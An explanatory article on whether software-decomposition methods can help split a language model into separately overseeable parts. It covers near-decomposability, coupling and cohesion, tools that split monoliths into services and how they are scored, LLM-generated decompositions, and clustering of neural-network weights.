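# Splitting a frontier AI model into separately overseen modules: what software decomposition can and cannot teach

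## What it means to split a program or a model into parts

Software decomposition means dividing a large program into smaller parts that people can build, change and run more or less independently. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s. They trace which pieces of code depend on which, group the pieces that depend on each other most, and score the result. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is also software, but nearly all of its behavior comes from one neural network. That network is a huge mathematical function that a training process produces, rather than code that programmers write.

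The people responsible for such a model would often like to deal with it in parts. A company might want to give vetted virologists access to everything a model contains about viruses and switch that off for everyone else. A regulator might want to test one dangerous ability without examining the rest. The question is whether the engineers' methods help with any of this.

### An online shop, in one piece and in four

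*Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems*, a 2019 guide from NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses a small online shop as its running example. The shop's software displays the catalog, takes orders, prepares shipments and bills customers.

Developers can write all of this as one program, in which the code for orders calls the code for shipping directly and waits for it to finish. Such a program is a monolith, meaning developers build and deploy it as one unit. If the shop wants to accept debit cards, developers have to rebuild and redeploy the whole program. If taking orders is slow, they have to buy bigger machines for the whole program, and if it crashes, the whole shop stops working.

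Or they can make each job a service, a separately deployed part that other parts reach only through a declared interface. The interface lists the requests the service accepts and the data that each request sends and gets back. A shipping service might accept a list of items and an address, and return a tracking number. The order service sends that request over the network, or leaves it in a queue for the shipping service to pick up. Only the billing service now has to handle debit cards.

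Lewis and Fowler (2014) described this style in *Microservices* when it was new, and attributed much of its appeal to its firm boundaries. In a monolith, often only documentation and discipline stop one programmer's code from using the internals of another's. Services make this much harder because they communicate over a network and usually keep their own databases. But network calls are slower than calls inside a program, so the interfaces have to be coarser, and a boundary in the wrong place is hard to move. Lewis and Fowler thought it reasonable advice to start with a monolith, keep it tidy, and split it only when it becomes a problem.

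"Module" is the looser word, covering any part of a program or network that somebody treats as a unit, such as a folder of code, one team's responsibility, or a cluster that an algorithm has picked out. Even a monolith can be full of modules, so calling a part a module doesn't show how strong its boundary is, and one always has to ask who drew the boundary and how.

### Where the boundaries should go

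The oldest of the classic ideas, near-decomposability, comes from outside software. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described it as a property that organizations, organisms and economies share. He illustrated it with a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

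The heat flows can be written as a table in which r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room. Every value outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. In the short run, each block behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each block depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

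The coupling between rooms, ε, is small but not zero, so heat spreads to every room over several days. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to monitor each room with its own thermometer.

Simon conceded that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He still thought such systems were common in nature, because those built from stable subassemblies are more likely to be completed. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart every time he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes roughly four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

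Simon also noted an exception to this block structure. Most industries in an economy deal heavily with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so the theory has to be adjusted for it. Language models also contain a hub of this kind.

Ten years later, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how a programmer should divide a program into modules. His test case is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would follow the flowchart, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print, and another to run them in sequence. Parnas proposed that each module should instead hide one design decision, so that no other module depends on what was decided. For example,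 one of his modules stores the lines, and the others can access the text only by calling its functions.

If the programmers decide to pack characters into memory differently, they have to change every module in the flowchart version, because every module uses the storage format, but only one module in Parnas's version. Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to start from the flowchart, and that good modules will mostly not correspond to steps in the processing.

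He also noted in passing that the two versions of the indexing program could be identical once assembled. The boundaries between parts exist in the source code and documents that people use to understand and change the program, and they need not leave any trace in what the machine runs. A trained network consists only of what the machine runs, with no source text in which a designer wrote down what each part was for.

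The vocabulary for judging a division into modules comes from *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974). Coupling is how strongly one module depends on another. It increases when the connection between them is complicated or obscure, and when the connection reaches inside a module instead of using its normal entry point. It also depends on what passes between the modules. Two modules are coupled least when they pass only data, more when one passes a switch that controls how the other does its work, and most when one rewrites the other's code.

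Cohesion, which they also called binding, is how strongly the contents of one module belong together. They graded it on six levels, from weakest to strongest: coincidental, logical, temporal, communicational, sequential and functional. The contents of a coincidental module have no meaningful relationship, while everything in a functional module contributes to a single job. Their rough test is to describe the module's purpose in one sentence, such as "Bill the customer". If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module is probably doing more than one thing.

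A person had to make these judgments by reading the code. Later tool builders have tried to reduce coupling to a simple index, but Stevens and colleagues doubted that anyone could. They did quantify the coupling created by shared storage. If M modules all use a common area of N data items, a change or an error can travel through each item from any module to any other, which makes N × M × (M − 1) paths. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 paths, even if most modules never touch most variables.

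Their method was for designing programs from scratch, which matters to anyone who hopes to split a finished model. They wrote that existing programs are hard to divide without making them more complicated, because the code overlaps so much. They listed cutting up a finished program as one of two ways to end up with coincidental cohesion, the lowest grade.

### What is inside a language model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

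A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, which determines how active it becomes, and contributes to the MLP's output in proportion to its activity. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

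In every layer, attention and the MLP read the running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results to it rather than replacing it. The residual stream looks a lot like the shared storage that worried Stevens and colleagues, with the further difficulty that its contents don't come with names, as the variables in a 1970s program did.

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that are learned in training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Weights correspond roughly to a program's code, and activations to the contents of its memory during a run. In software, static analysis finds dependencies by reading code without running it, and dynamic analysis records what happens during runs. The counterparts for a model are examining its weights and recording its activations.

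Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Further training then shapes the model into an assistant. Ordinarily, nothing in this procedure requires internal boundaries. Simon's reason to expect them anyway does not obviously apply, because training adjusts the complete network together from the first step rather than assembling it piece by piece. Many researchers report that training results in superposition, where the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them.

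Some models do have partitions. In a mixture of experts, many small subnetworks, called experts, usually replace each layer's single MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Despite the name, developers do not normally assign the experts subjects such as virology or tax. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the main purpose is to make a model larger without increasing the computation each step requires. It also argues that experts come to specialize during training, as do groups of neurons in ordinary models.

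Xiao and colleagues call the ordinary kind of model monolithic, which fits because developers train and serve it as one network. Spreading the model over many chips or running thousands of copies doesn't create boundaries inside it, just as a busy shop doesn't divide its monolith by running many copies side by side.

### What an overseer would want from a part

Overseeing a part separately means being able to inspect it, test it alone, switch it off, and see everything that crosses its boundary. A well-built service, such as the shop's billing service, allows all four.

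A reviewer can inspect the service because it has its own code and database. Someone who has examined both has seen nearly everything that determines how the service bills people. The codebase is also small, which makes testing faster, according to NIST.

To test the service alone, developers send it the requests that the order service would send and check the replies. Lewis and Fowler mention a team in Australia that writes down the expected requests and replies as a contract before writing any code, then builds the service only until it meets that contract. Such a test is informative if the service behaves the same way in the live shop. Stevens and colleagues call a module predictable when identical inputs always produce identical behavior, and note that a module can be free of errors and still be unpredictable. Their example is a module that alternately returns zero and one. If one user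 calls it an odd number of times, all the other users get the wrong answer.

Switching off one part of a system requires that its function stop and that everything else keep working. Engineers use a circuit breaker to cut off calls to a service once its failures pass a threshold. The breaker can sit in the caller, in the service or in a proxy between them. NIST recommends the proxy because then nobody has to trust the caller or the service to operate the breaker properly. Netflix deliberately disables its own services during the working day to check that the rest of the system keeps working.

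The same proxy can meet the last requirement, because all messages to and from the service go through it and an overseer can log them. The messages also have to be readable, since a complete log of numbers that nobody can interpret would show that something crossed the boundary but not what it was.

These standards apply to one part at a time, so all four of a shop's services can meet them and the shop as a whole can still malfunction. Suppose the order service gets no reply and resends its request, and the shipping service correctly ships both. Lewis and Fowler warn about such problems between services, and add that a bad split only moves complexity from the parts into the connections, where it is harder to see.

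An ordinary language model has one declared boundary, around the whole network, where tokens go in and probabilities come out. Can any part of the model have a boundary as good as the billing service's, and do coupling, cohesion and the tools based on them help anyone find or make one? Simon began his paper by cautioning that an analogy is only as good as the similarities it rests on, which may be superficial.

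People who work on the problem lean toward one of four views. Some think that training already leaves clusters in a network, and that methods like those used to split code can find them. Others expect to find no boundaries, because the same neurons and the same residual stream serve many purposes. Another group would build the boundaries in during training, so that each ability ends up where the developers chose. The rest would keep the network whole and split the system around it into separate models and ordinary programs, each with its own job and permissions.

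## How software tools find services in a monolith, and how well they do

Developers who split a monolith have to decide which classes go into which service. A class is the basic unit of a program in Java, the language of nearly all the applications in this research, and it combines data with the functions that work on that data. A small shop's application might have forty classes. The largest application in the tests below has 1,286, far too many to sort by intuition.

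Several tools can propose how to split a monolith into services, and software is about as easy a setting for this kind of clustering as there is. The parts have names, and somebody wrote each of them for a reason. Sometimes a team has already split the same program by hand, so researchers can compare a tool's proposal with the team's. If the methods struggle with software, they will probably struggle more with a neural network, which has none of these advantages.

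### Clustering code without running it

Bunch, the best known of the older tools, uses static analysis. It starts from a dependency graph, with a node for every class and an edge wherever one class uses another. It then looks for a good partition, meaning a way of sorting all the nodes into groups so that each node is in exactly one. "Good" means a high value of a score called TurboMQ, which Ibrahim (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization*, gives in a form equivalent to this:

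TurboMQ = Σ<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub> / (μ<sub>i</sub> + ½ε<sub>i</sub>)

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the number of edges inside group i, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the number of edges between group i and the other groups. A group with only internal edges adds 1 to the total, and a group with no internal edges adds nothing.

Suppose a program has six classes. A, B and C all depend on each other, forming a triangle of three edges. D, E and F form a second triangle, and a single edge from C to D joins the two. If Bunch cuts the graph at that edge, each group has three edges inside and one crossing, so each adds 3/3.5 and the total is 1.71. If it splits off F alone, the other five classes have five edges inside and two crossing, which adds 5/6, and F adds nothing, so the total is 0.83. Leaving all six together gives a total of 1.

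Six classes can be partitioned in 203 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all, but twenty can be partitioned in about 52 trillion. Bunch therefore searches for a high-scoring partition. One of its methods, hill climbing, moves one class at a time to a different group, keeps the change if the score goes up, and stops when no single move helps. From the bad split with F on its own, the best first move is to put E with F, which raises the score from 0.83 to 1.30. Moving D as well raises it to 1.71, and the search ends there. On a large graph, this kind of search can stop at a partition that no single move improves but that isn't the best overall, and runs from different starting points can produce different partitions.

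A bigger difficulty is that the dependency graph is incomplete. Business programs in Java often choose which class to load only once they are running, so some dependencies aren't visible in the code. A plain list of dependencies also doesn't show which ones belong to the same job, such as checking out a basket. Mono2Micro is designed to supply this missing information.

### Clustering what runs together

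IBM developed Mono2Micro and released it as a product in January 2021. *Mono2Micro* (Kalia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) explains how the tool works, mostly using JPetStore, a sample online pet shop often used in this literature.

The tool relies on dynamic analysis, so somebody first has to record the program running. They list use cases, things a user might want to do, such as browsing products or creating an account. They add probes to the code that log every time a function starts or finishes. Then they click through the use cases one by one and label each recording. For JPetStore, Kalia and colleagues recorded ten use cases, which ran 37 of the 42 classes.

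The raw recordings, called traces, are long and repetitive. Mono2Micro drops duplicates, collapses loops, and keeps only the record of which class called which, starting from the class that first responded to the user's click. The use case "click_item" becomes a chain of four classes, in which ViewCategoryController calls PetStoreImpl, which calls SqlMapCategoryDao, which calls Category. The use case "update_item" becomes three chains of two classes, one for each call from UpdateCartQuantitiesController to Cart, CartItem and Item.

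Next, the tool calculates the similarity of each pair of classes by adding up four features. In the formulas below, C is the set of all classes, U is the set of all use cases, and U(a) is the set of use cases in which class a runs. U(a↔b) is the set of use cases in which either a or b calls the other directly. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

The first feature is the direct call relation:

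DCR(a, b) = |U(a↔b)| / |U(a) ∪ U(b)|

This is the number of use cases in which one class calls the other, divided by the number that involve at least one of the two. If class a runs in two use cases, class b runs in those two and one more, and one calls the other in only one use case, the value is 1/3.

The second is the indirect call relation. It has the same formula but counts use cases in which a chain of calls connects the two classes through at least one other class. ViewCategoryController and Category have this relation in "click_item".

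The third feature, the direct call pattern, is for classes that may never call each other but deal with the same third class:

DCP(a, b) = Σ<sub>x</sub> |U(a↔x) ∩ U(b↔x)| / ((|C| − 2) × |U|)

The sum runs over every class x other than a and b. Suppose there are five classes and two use cases. In the first use case, a and b both call classes 3 and 5. In the second, they have no partner in common. That makes two matches out of a possible six (three other classes × two use cases), so the value is again 1/3. The fourth feature, the indirect call pattern, is calculated the same way for indirect calls.

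Mono2Micro gives the four features equal weight, but they don't have equal influence. In an application with 100 classes, two classes that call each other every time either of them runs get a full point from the first feature, while two classes that both call the same other class in every use case get only 1/98 of a point from the third feature. The pattern features can make much difference only for classes that share many partners.

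The last step is hierarchical clustering. Each class starts as its own cluster. The tool repeatedly merges the two clusters whose classes are most similar on average, until it reaches the number of clusters the user asked for.

Kalia and colleagues asked the tool for five partitions, which they named init, item, register, order and browse. The tool tags each class with the use cases it ran in, so a developer can see why it was put in its partition. In the register partition, SignonController ran in "init" and "login_user", and AccountValidator ran in "register_user" and "submit_user". The two classes share no use case, but grouping them makes sense because both deal with accounts.

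The init partition is less convincing. It contains ListOrdersController and ViewOrderController, which, judging by their names, belong with orders. They ran only in the "init" use case, which is apparently program startup. Stevens and colleagues called this temporal cohesion, meaning that the contents are related mainly by when they run. A developer would spot the mistake, but only from the class names.

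### Five scores for a split

Kalia and colleagues judged splits by five scores, and much of the later work uses the same ones.

Structural modularity, or SM, is average cohesion minus average coupling. If there are M partitions, partition i has m<sub>i</sub> classes and μ<sub>i</sub> internal edges, and σ<sub>ij</sub> edges run between partitions i and j, then:

SM = (average over partitions of μ<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>²) − (average over pairs of partitions of σ<sub>ij</sub> / (2 × m<sub>i</sub> × m<sub>j</sub>))

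A higher SM is better. For the two triangles, splitting at the edge between C and D gives each side a cohesion of 3/9, so the average cohesion is 0.33. One edge runs between two groups of three, so the coupling is 1/18, or 0.06. SM is the difference, about 0.28.

Splitting off F alone gives the group of five a cohesion of 5/25 and F a cohesion of zero, for an average of 0.1. Two edges cross the boundary, so the coupling is 2/(2 × 5 × 1), or 0.2, and SM is −0.1. The uncut graph has a cohesion of 7/36 and no coupling, so its SM is 0.19. SM therefore correctly ranks this bad split below no split.

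Lower is better for the other four.

Inter-call percentage is the share of calls recorded at runtime that go from one partition to another. It's worth measuring because calls between services are slow, but a monolith that hasn't been split gets the best possible score, zero.

Business context purity measures how many use cases each partition serves, using entropy, a standard measure of how mixed something is. The formula gives every use case equal weight, so it equals the natural logarithm of the number of use cases, averaged over the partitions. A partition that serves one use case scores 0, and one that serves three scores about 1.1.

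Interface number is the average number of interfaces per service. Non-extreme distribution, despite its name, is the share of partitions of extreme size (fewer than 5 classes or more than 20).

### Mono2Micro against four other tools

Kalia and colleagues compared Mono2Micro with Bunch and three tools designed to find services:

- FoSCI clusters classes by their appearances in traces, which produces small groups, and then uses a genetic algorithm to merge the groups into services. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate answers and recombines the best ones.
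- CoGCN trains a small neural network on the graph of classes, in a way that limits the influence of outliers, classes that don't fit well anywhere.
- MEM links classes that developers tend to change at the same time or that use similar vocabulary, and cuts the weakest links.

The test covered four open-source applications and three from companies. All five tools used data that Mono2Micro had collected, converted to each tool's format. The table shows the median scores for DayTrader, a stock-trading application with 109 classes.

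| Score on DayTrader | Mono2Micro | FoSCI | CoGCN | Bunch | MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity (higher is better) | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.089 |
| Inter-call percentage (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.748 | 0.455 | 0.572 | 0.355 |
| Business context purity (lower is better) | 0.907 | 1.641 | 1.073 | 1.858 | 1.965 |
| Interface number (lower is better) | 1.922 | 3.489 | 2.880 | no value | 4.200 |
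| Non-extreme distribution (lower is better) | 0.338 | 0.697 | 0.663 | 0.582 | 1.000 |

Mono2Micro scored best on every measure except the first, on which it scored worst. The purity figures correspond to about 2.5 use cases per partition for Mono2Micro and 6.4 for Bunch.

Mono2Micro was best or joint best on purity in five of the seven applications, and on non-extreme distribution also in five. It was best on inter-call percentage in three, but never on SM. Bunch had the highest SM in five applications and MEM in the other two.

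Each tool did best on a score close to its own goal. Mono2Micro groups classes by use case, and purity counts use cases. Bunch searches for high cohesion and low coupling, and SM is cohesion minus coupling. Which tool is better therefore depends partly on which goal is right, and the scores can't show that.

Kalia and colleagues also suspect that Bunch owed some of its high SM to making large partitions. In all five applications where Bunch had the higher SM, its non-extreme distribution was worse than Mono2Micro's. That isn't proof, because the measure counts a partition of two classes as extreme, just like one of two hundred. But the explanation is possible, because SM averages over partitions regardless of their size, so one enormous, loosely connected partition lowers the average cohesion no more than a tiny loose one does.

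Inter-call percentage has the same weakness. On one of the company applications, FoSCI had by far the lowest value, 0.021, compared with 0.329 for Mono2Micro. But 69% of FoSCI's partitions there were of extreme size, compared with 12% of Mono2Micro's. Calls within a partition don't count towards the percentage, and Kalia and colleagues think FoSCI had left big chunks of the monolith intact.

### What the traces leave out

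The problem with dynamic analysis is simpler. It misses any code that doesn't run while the traces are recorded. In the two largest applications, with 245 and 1,286 classes, the recorded use cases ran only 24% and 19% of the classes. This matters a lot to an overseer, who may care most about what the program does rarely.

Recording for longer doesn't necessarily capture more of a program's behavior. For *From Monolith to Microservices Static and Dynamic Analysis Comparison* (2022), Andrade, Santos and Silva monitored a web application in production for three weeks and collected 490 GB of logs. Users triggered only 44% of the controllers, which are pieces of code that each handle one kind of request. An expert who clicked around for an hour triggered 84%, and a suite of 200 automated tests triggered 96%.

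Even for the controllers that did run, static analysis and the tests gave different results. Andrade and colleagues compared the kinds of stored record that each method found a controller using. On average, static analysis found 95% of what the tests found, missing some cases that the program settles only at runtime. The tests found only 71% of what static analysis found, because much of what a controller does depends on what the user enters and what is in the database.

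Andrade and colleagues found that neither static nor dynamic data produced clearly better splits, and that dynamic data took far more effort to collect. They clustered the stored records of two applications using each kind of data and compared the results with splits by people who knew the systems. Their measure, MoJoFM, counts how many times one would have to move an item or merge two groups to turn one split into the other. Identical splits score 100%. Splits from static data averaged 68% on one application and 59% on the other. Splits from dynamic data averaged between 57.5% and 71%, depending on the application and the kind of recording.

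Similarity also varied widely around these averages. On the first application, the static split was 83% similar to the expert's with eight groups, but only 45% similar with ten. Users have to choose the number of groups, and in practice they seem to have little to go on. Half of the Mono2Micro users who answered a survey by Kalia and colleagues had left it at the default. One had asked for more than five services because the customer expected that.

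Most of the survey's 21 respondents had over ten years in the industry, but few had used the tool on more than three applications. Just over half agreed that its partitions matched what the business does. When Kalia and colleagues asked what else the tool should take into account, respondents rated database interactions and database transactions highest, with 64% calling each extremely important, compared with 50% for the static call graph. A transaction is a set of changes that must all go through or not at all, such as charging a card and recording the order.

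Mono2Micro ignored both. This is a weakness, because two classes that never call each other can still be tightly coupled if they read and write the same table. This is the shared storage problem that Stevens and colleagues described.

The tool still helped people understand a program. Nearly two thirds of respondents said it had found code that might never run, and one said it made the interactions between classes clearer. But this is less demanding than drawing boundaries that somebody can rely on.

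### Whether a good score means a good boundary

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a good split has high cohesion and low coupling. In *Using Cohesion and Coupling for Software Remodularization*, Candela and colleagues (2016) checked whether developers aim for the best balance of the two. They measured how 100 open-source systems were organized and surveyed 29 developers about how they decide to organize code. They concluded that cohesion and coupling are only part of what developers consider.

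Stability also matters, because developers who know where everything is don't want a tool to rearrange it with every release. Ibrahim tried limiting how far a new split of Xwork, a Java framework, could depart from the old one. Moving three classes gave a cohesion score of 0.592 and moving six gave 0.598, a difference so small that it is a weak reason to prefer one split over the other.

In *From Monolith to Microservices* (January 2026), Weerasinghe, Kularathne and colleagues compared nine tools on four open-source applications, trying to find the best. They combined four of the scores into one, giving SM three times the weight of each of the others, and ranked HDBScan first. HDBScan groups similar classes where they are densely packed and treats the sparse areas between groups as boundaries.

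The ranking doesn't hold up well. Weerasinghe and colleagues ran only two of the nine tools themselves and took the other scores from earlier papers. HDBScan's scores come from the paper that introduced it. According to those figures, between 70% and 90% of HDBScan's services were of extreme size. On DayTrader they averaged 0.05 interfaces each, so if the figure is right, nearly all of them had no interface at all, and it's hard to see what such a service would be for. The comparison also ranks Mono2Micro third overall, even though its combined score is below average on all four applications. Weerasinghe and colleagues do call the rankings indicative rather than definitive, and they say some of the extreme values can't be verified.

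The same tool can also get very different scores on the same application. CoGCN's SM on DayTrader is 0.49 in this comparison and 0.086 in the one by Kalia and colleagues. Versions, settings and graph construction all vary between papers. Anyone setting a threshold, such as "SM above 0.3 means that a boundary is sound", would first have to hold all of these constant.

The choice of weights also affects which tool ranks first. In *TripleBound*, Weerasinghe, Kularathne and colleagues (2026) compare their own tool with two others. It ranks first on three of four applications under the weights they chose, but on only two of those three under other weights.

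A much better test is to compare a tool's split with one that real developers made. *MicroAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten Java applications. Five already existed both as a monolith and as microservices. For each of the other five, the researchers merged a published set of microservices into a monolith and used the original services as the answer key.

The MicroAgent paper compared six tools. MicroAgent itself divides the work among several language-model agents. One identifies business areas, such as orders or payments, others collect the classes for each area, another handles classes that several services need, and the last reviews the result. The second tool was a plain language model, which got the source code, the database files and one request to split the program. The other four were Mono2Micro, MonoEmbed, MOSAIC and CARGO. MonoEmbed uses a language model to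 turn each class into a vector and then clusters the vectors. MOSAIC and CARGO cluster a graph produced by static analysis.

Su and colleagues measured the match by pairing each proposed service with the real service it overlapped most, then dividing the number of classes the two shared by the size of the larger one. They also did the reverse, pairing each real service with a proposed one, and averaged the results, giving larger services more weight. In the table, modularity is the share of a partition's dependencies that stay inside it, and purity is reversed so that higher is better for every measure.

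| Tool | Modularity | Business context purity | Match with the real services |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroAgent | 93.0 | 34.6 | 89.2% |
| Plain language model | 82.9 | 33.7 | 71.6% |
| MOSAIC | 83.1 | 45.5 | 44.3% |
| MonoEmbed | 38.5 | 42.3 | 37.3% |
| Mono2Micro | 73.6 | 41.1 | 31.1% |
| CARGO | 42.6 | 26.6 | 21.1% |

MOSAIC and the plain language model have nearly the same modularity, but one matches the real services far better than the other. MonoEmbed has about half of Mono2Micro's modularity and a slightly better match. The three tools with the highest purity all have a match below 45%. Modularity has some value, since the tool with the best modularity also has the best match, but a reader could not predict the third column from the first two.

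The averages for MOSAIC and CARGO may not be comparable with the rest, because MOSAIC failed on two of the applications and CARGO on seven. The task was also easier than splitting an old monolith that nobody has ever split. The tools were given the number of services to aim for, which a real team often doesn't know. The applications are public, so the language models may have seen them in training, along with the correct splits. Five of the monoliths were originally microservices, so some traces of the old boundaries may survive in the code. Even so, only about half of MicroAgent's services were at least 90% similar to a real one, compared with 10% of the plain language model's and none of Mono2Micro's.

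Language models probably did so much better than clustering because they can read class names, comments and database tables, which contain a lot of the information about where a service should end. When Su and colleagues withheld the dependency analysis from MicroAgent, its match dropped from 89% to 80%, still well ahead of every clustering tool.

Reading the code leads to its own kinds of mistakes. In an online mall called gulimall, the plain language model put a class named OrderItemVo into both the cart service and the order service, seemingly because the name resembles CartItemVo. The code uses the class to submit orders and reserve stock, so it belongs with orders and the warehouse. In JPetStore, the model listed three database tables as classes in the catalog service.

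OrderItemVo is also an example of a shared class, which the older tools can't handle. It belongs in two services, and a utility class in the same application belongs in five. The developers of the real microservices gave each service its own copy. Mono2Micro puts every class in exactly one partition, so it found only 31.5% of the places where a shared class was needed, while MicroAgent found 93.6%. A method that puts a shared class in only one service will put the boundary in the wrong place, even if the method scores well.

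*LLMs for Architectural Refactoring*, a June 2026 conference paper by Sambu and Capuano, partly conflicts with this. They had four language models split four systems that also exist as real microservices. The models' splits scored better than those of established tools on purity and on avoiding circular dependencies, but the established tools came much closer to the real services, with a MoJoFM 62% higher. In MicroAgent's test, the plain language model was closer to the real services. The two studies used different systems, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the conflict. In both studies, though, the tools with better purity were worse at finding the services that developers had built.

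The real services reflect only one team's decisions, and another split might have worked just as well. A low match therefore doesn't prove that a boundary is bad, but the scores don't prove that it's good either.

### Whether language models agree with each other

If several language models independently drew the same boundaries, that would be some evidence that the boundaries are real. Work from 2026 only partly shows whether models agree in this way.

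Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI and DeepSeek written descriptions of two monoliths and asked the models to split them into services. Some prompts included examples of other splits. The prompt made more difference than which company's model was used. With examples, the models proposed more services, and those services were smaller and had fewer connections between them than the ones proposed without examples.

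That is some agreement, but it isn't reassuring, because if the number and size of the parts depend on how the request is phrased, at least some of the boundaries come from the request rather than the program. Su and colleagues included plain models from three companies in their test, and all of them matched the real services by between 70% and 73%. The similar scores might mean that the models drew similar boundaries, or that they made different mistakes in similar amounts.

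*From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, OpenAI's o3, on two small applications, PetClinic and Bookstore. The model saw only the written requirements, and the researchers compared the services it proposed with those developers had implemented. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and invented services and is 1 for a perfect answer, was about 0.79 without examples in the prompt and 0.97 with them. The model did worse on the connections between services, scoring 0.61 without examples and 0.82 with them. Without examples, it proposed many connections that the real system doesn't have.

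Even with an F1 of 0.97, a list of sensible services can cut through many dependencies in the code. Silva, Sousa Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Validation of LLM-Generated Microservice Decompositions Using Source-Code Dependencies*, checked o3's splits of the same two applications against the code. Only 68% of the dependencies in PetClinic stayed inside a service, and 83% in Bookstore. For example, the code that handles requests about pets depends directly on the code that looks up their owners, but o3 put the two in different services. This isn't necessarily wrong, because developers can replace such a dependency with a request through an interface, but doing so takes work.

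Silva and colleagues also found that a split can score better by leaving classes out. The Bookstore split from the prompt without examples had 34 dependencies crossing a boundary, compared with 52 for the other split. But it had left out the 13 classes that handle logging in, which a security reviewer would probably want to see first. Because those classes weren't assigned to any service, their dependencies weren't counted as crossings. When the researchers compared only the classes that both splits covered, each split had exactly 34 crossings.

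None of this work shows how much a single model's results vary from run to run. Albuquerque and colleagues ran each prompt once per application, and Pereira and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work.

Experts also question some of the boundaries that language models propose. For *Automating Domain-Driven Design* (2026), experts who knew a system called SecuRooms reviewed splits that language models had proposed for it. One expert saw no point in Claude's separation of access control from identity, because the two depend on each other. But the experts liked a proposal to give encryption its own part, which the existing system didn't really have. The prompt had told the models to question any part that seemed too large, which may be why they sometimes split the system more finely than the experts would have.

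## The view that a trained network can be clustered like code

A neural network looks like ideal input for a tool such as Bunch, which needs a dependency graph. A network is practically one already, with neurons as the nodes and weights as the strengths of the connections between them. Static analysis can miss dependencies in a Java program, but a network's weight file contains every connection. Dynamic analysis is easier too, because a computer can run thousands of inputs through the network and record each neuron's activity on each one.

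There is also reason to expect clusters, since brains and engineered systems are often modular and people have found modules in networks by hand. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) mentions a group of neurons in an image model that detects cars by combining the outputs of neurons that detect parts of cars. If such groups are common, an algorithm might find them all, and an overseer could then study or switch off the ones that matter. The groups wouldn't have to be completely separate, just as somebody can study each of Simon's rooms on its own for a few hours even though heat leaks between them.

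### Clustering the weights

Most clustering methods look for groups whose members have more connections to each other than to outsiders. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, pointed out that this doesn't suit a layered network, because neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other. So they grouped neurons in the same layer that had similar connections to the adjacent layers. When they trained a network on data made up of several unrelated problems, their method split it into several small independent networks. This is a useful check, but the problems were separate to begin with.

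Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, kept the circles of friends and let each cluster span several layers. They gave each connection the absolute value of its weight, so a strong inhibiting connection counts as much as a strong exciting one. They then scored partitions by the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>i</sub> / vol<sub>i</sub>

W<sub>i</sub> is the total weight of the connections between cluster i and the rest of the network. vol<sub>i</sub> is the sum of each neuron's connection weights over all the neurons in cluster i, so a connection inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end. A lower n-cut is better. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster.

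In the Bunch example, each of the two triangles has three internal edges, which count twice, and one edge that leaves the triangle, so vol<sub>i</sub> is 7 and the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Splitting off F alone gives 2/2 + 2/12, or about 1.17.

Bunch's score, TurboMQ, was 1.71 and 0.83 for the same two splits. For each split, TurboMQ and the n-cut add up to 2. In Bunch's notation, W<sub>i</sub> is ε<sub>i</sub> and vol<sub>i</sub> is 2μ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>, so μ<sub>i</sub> / (μ<sub>i</sub> + ½ε<sub>i</sub>) is the same as 1 − W<sub>i</sub> / vol<sub>i</sub>. For k clusters, TurboMQ is therefore k minus the n-cut, which means Filan and colleagues were in effect giving neural networks the score that software engineers give to code.

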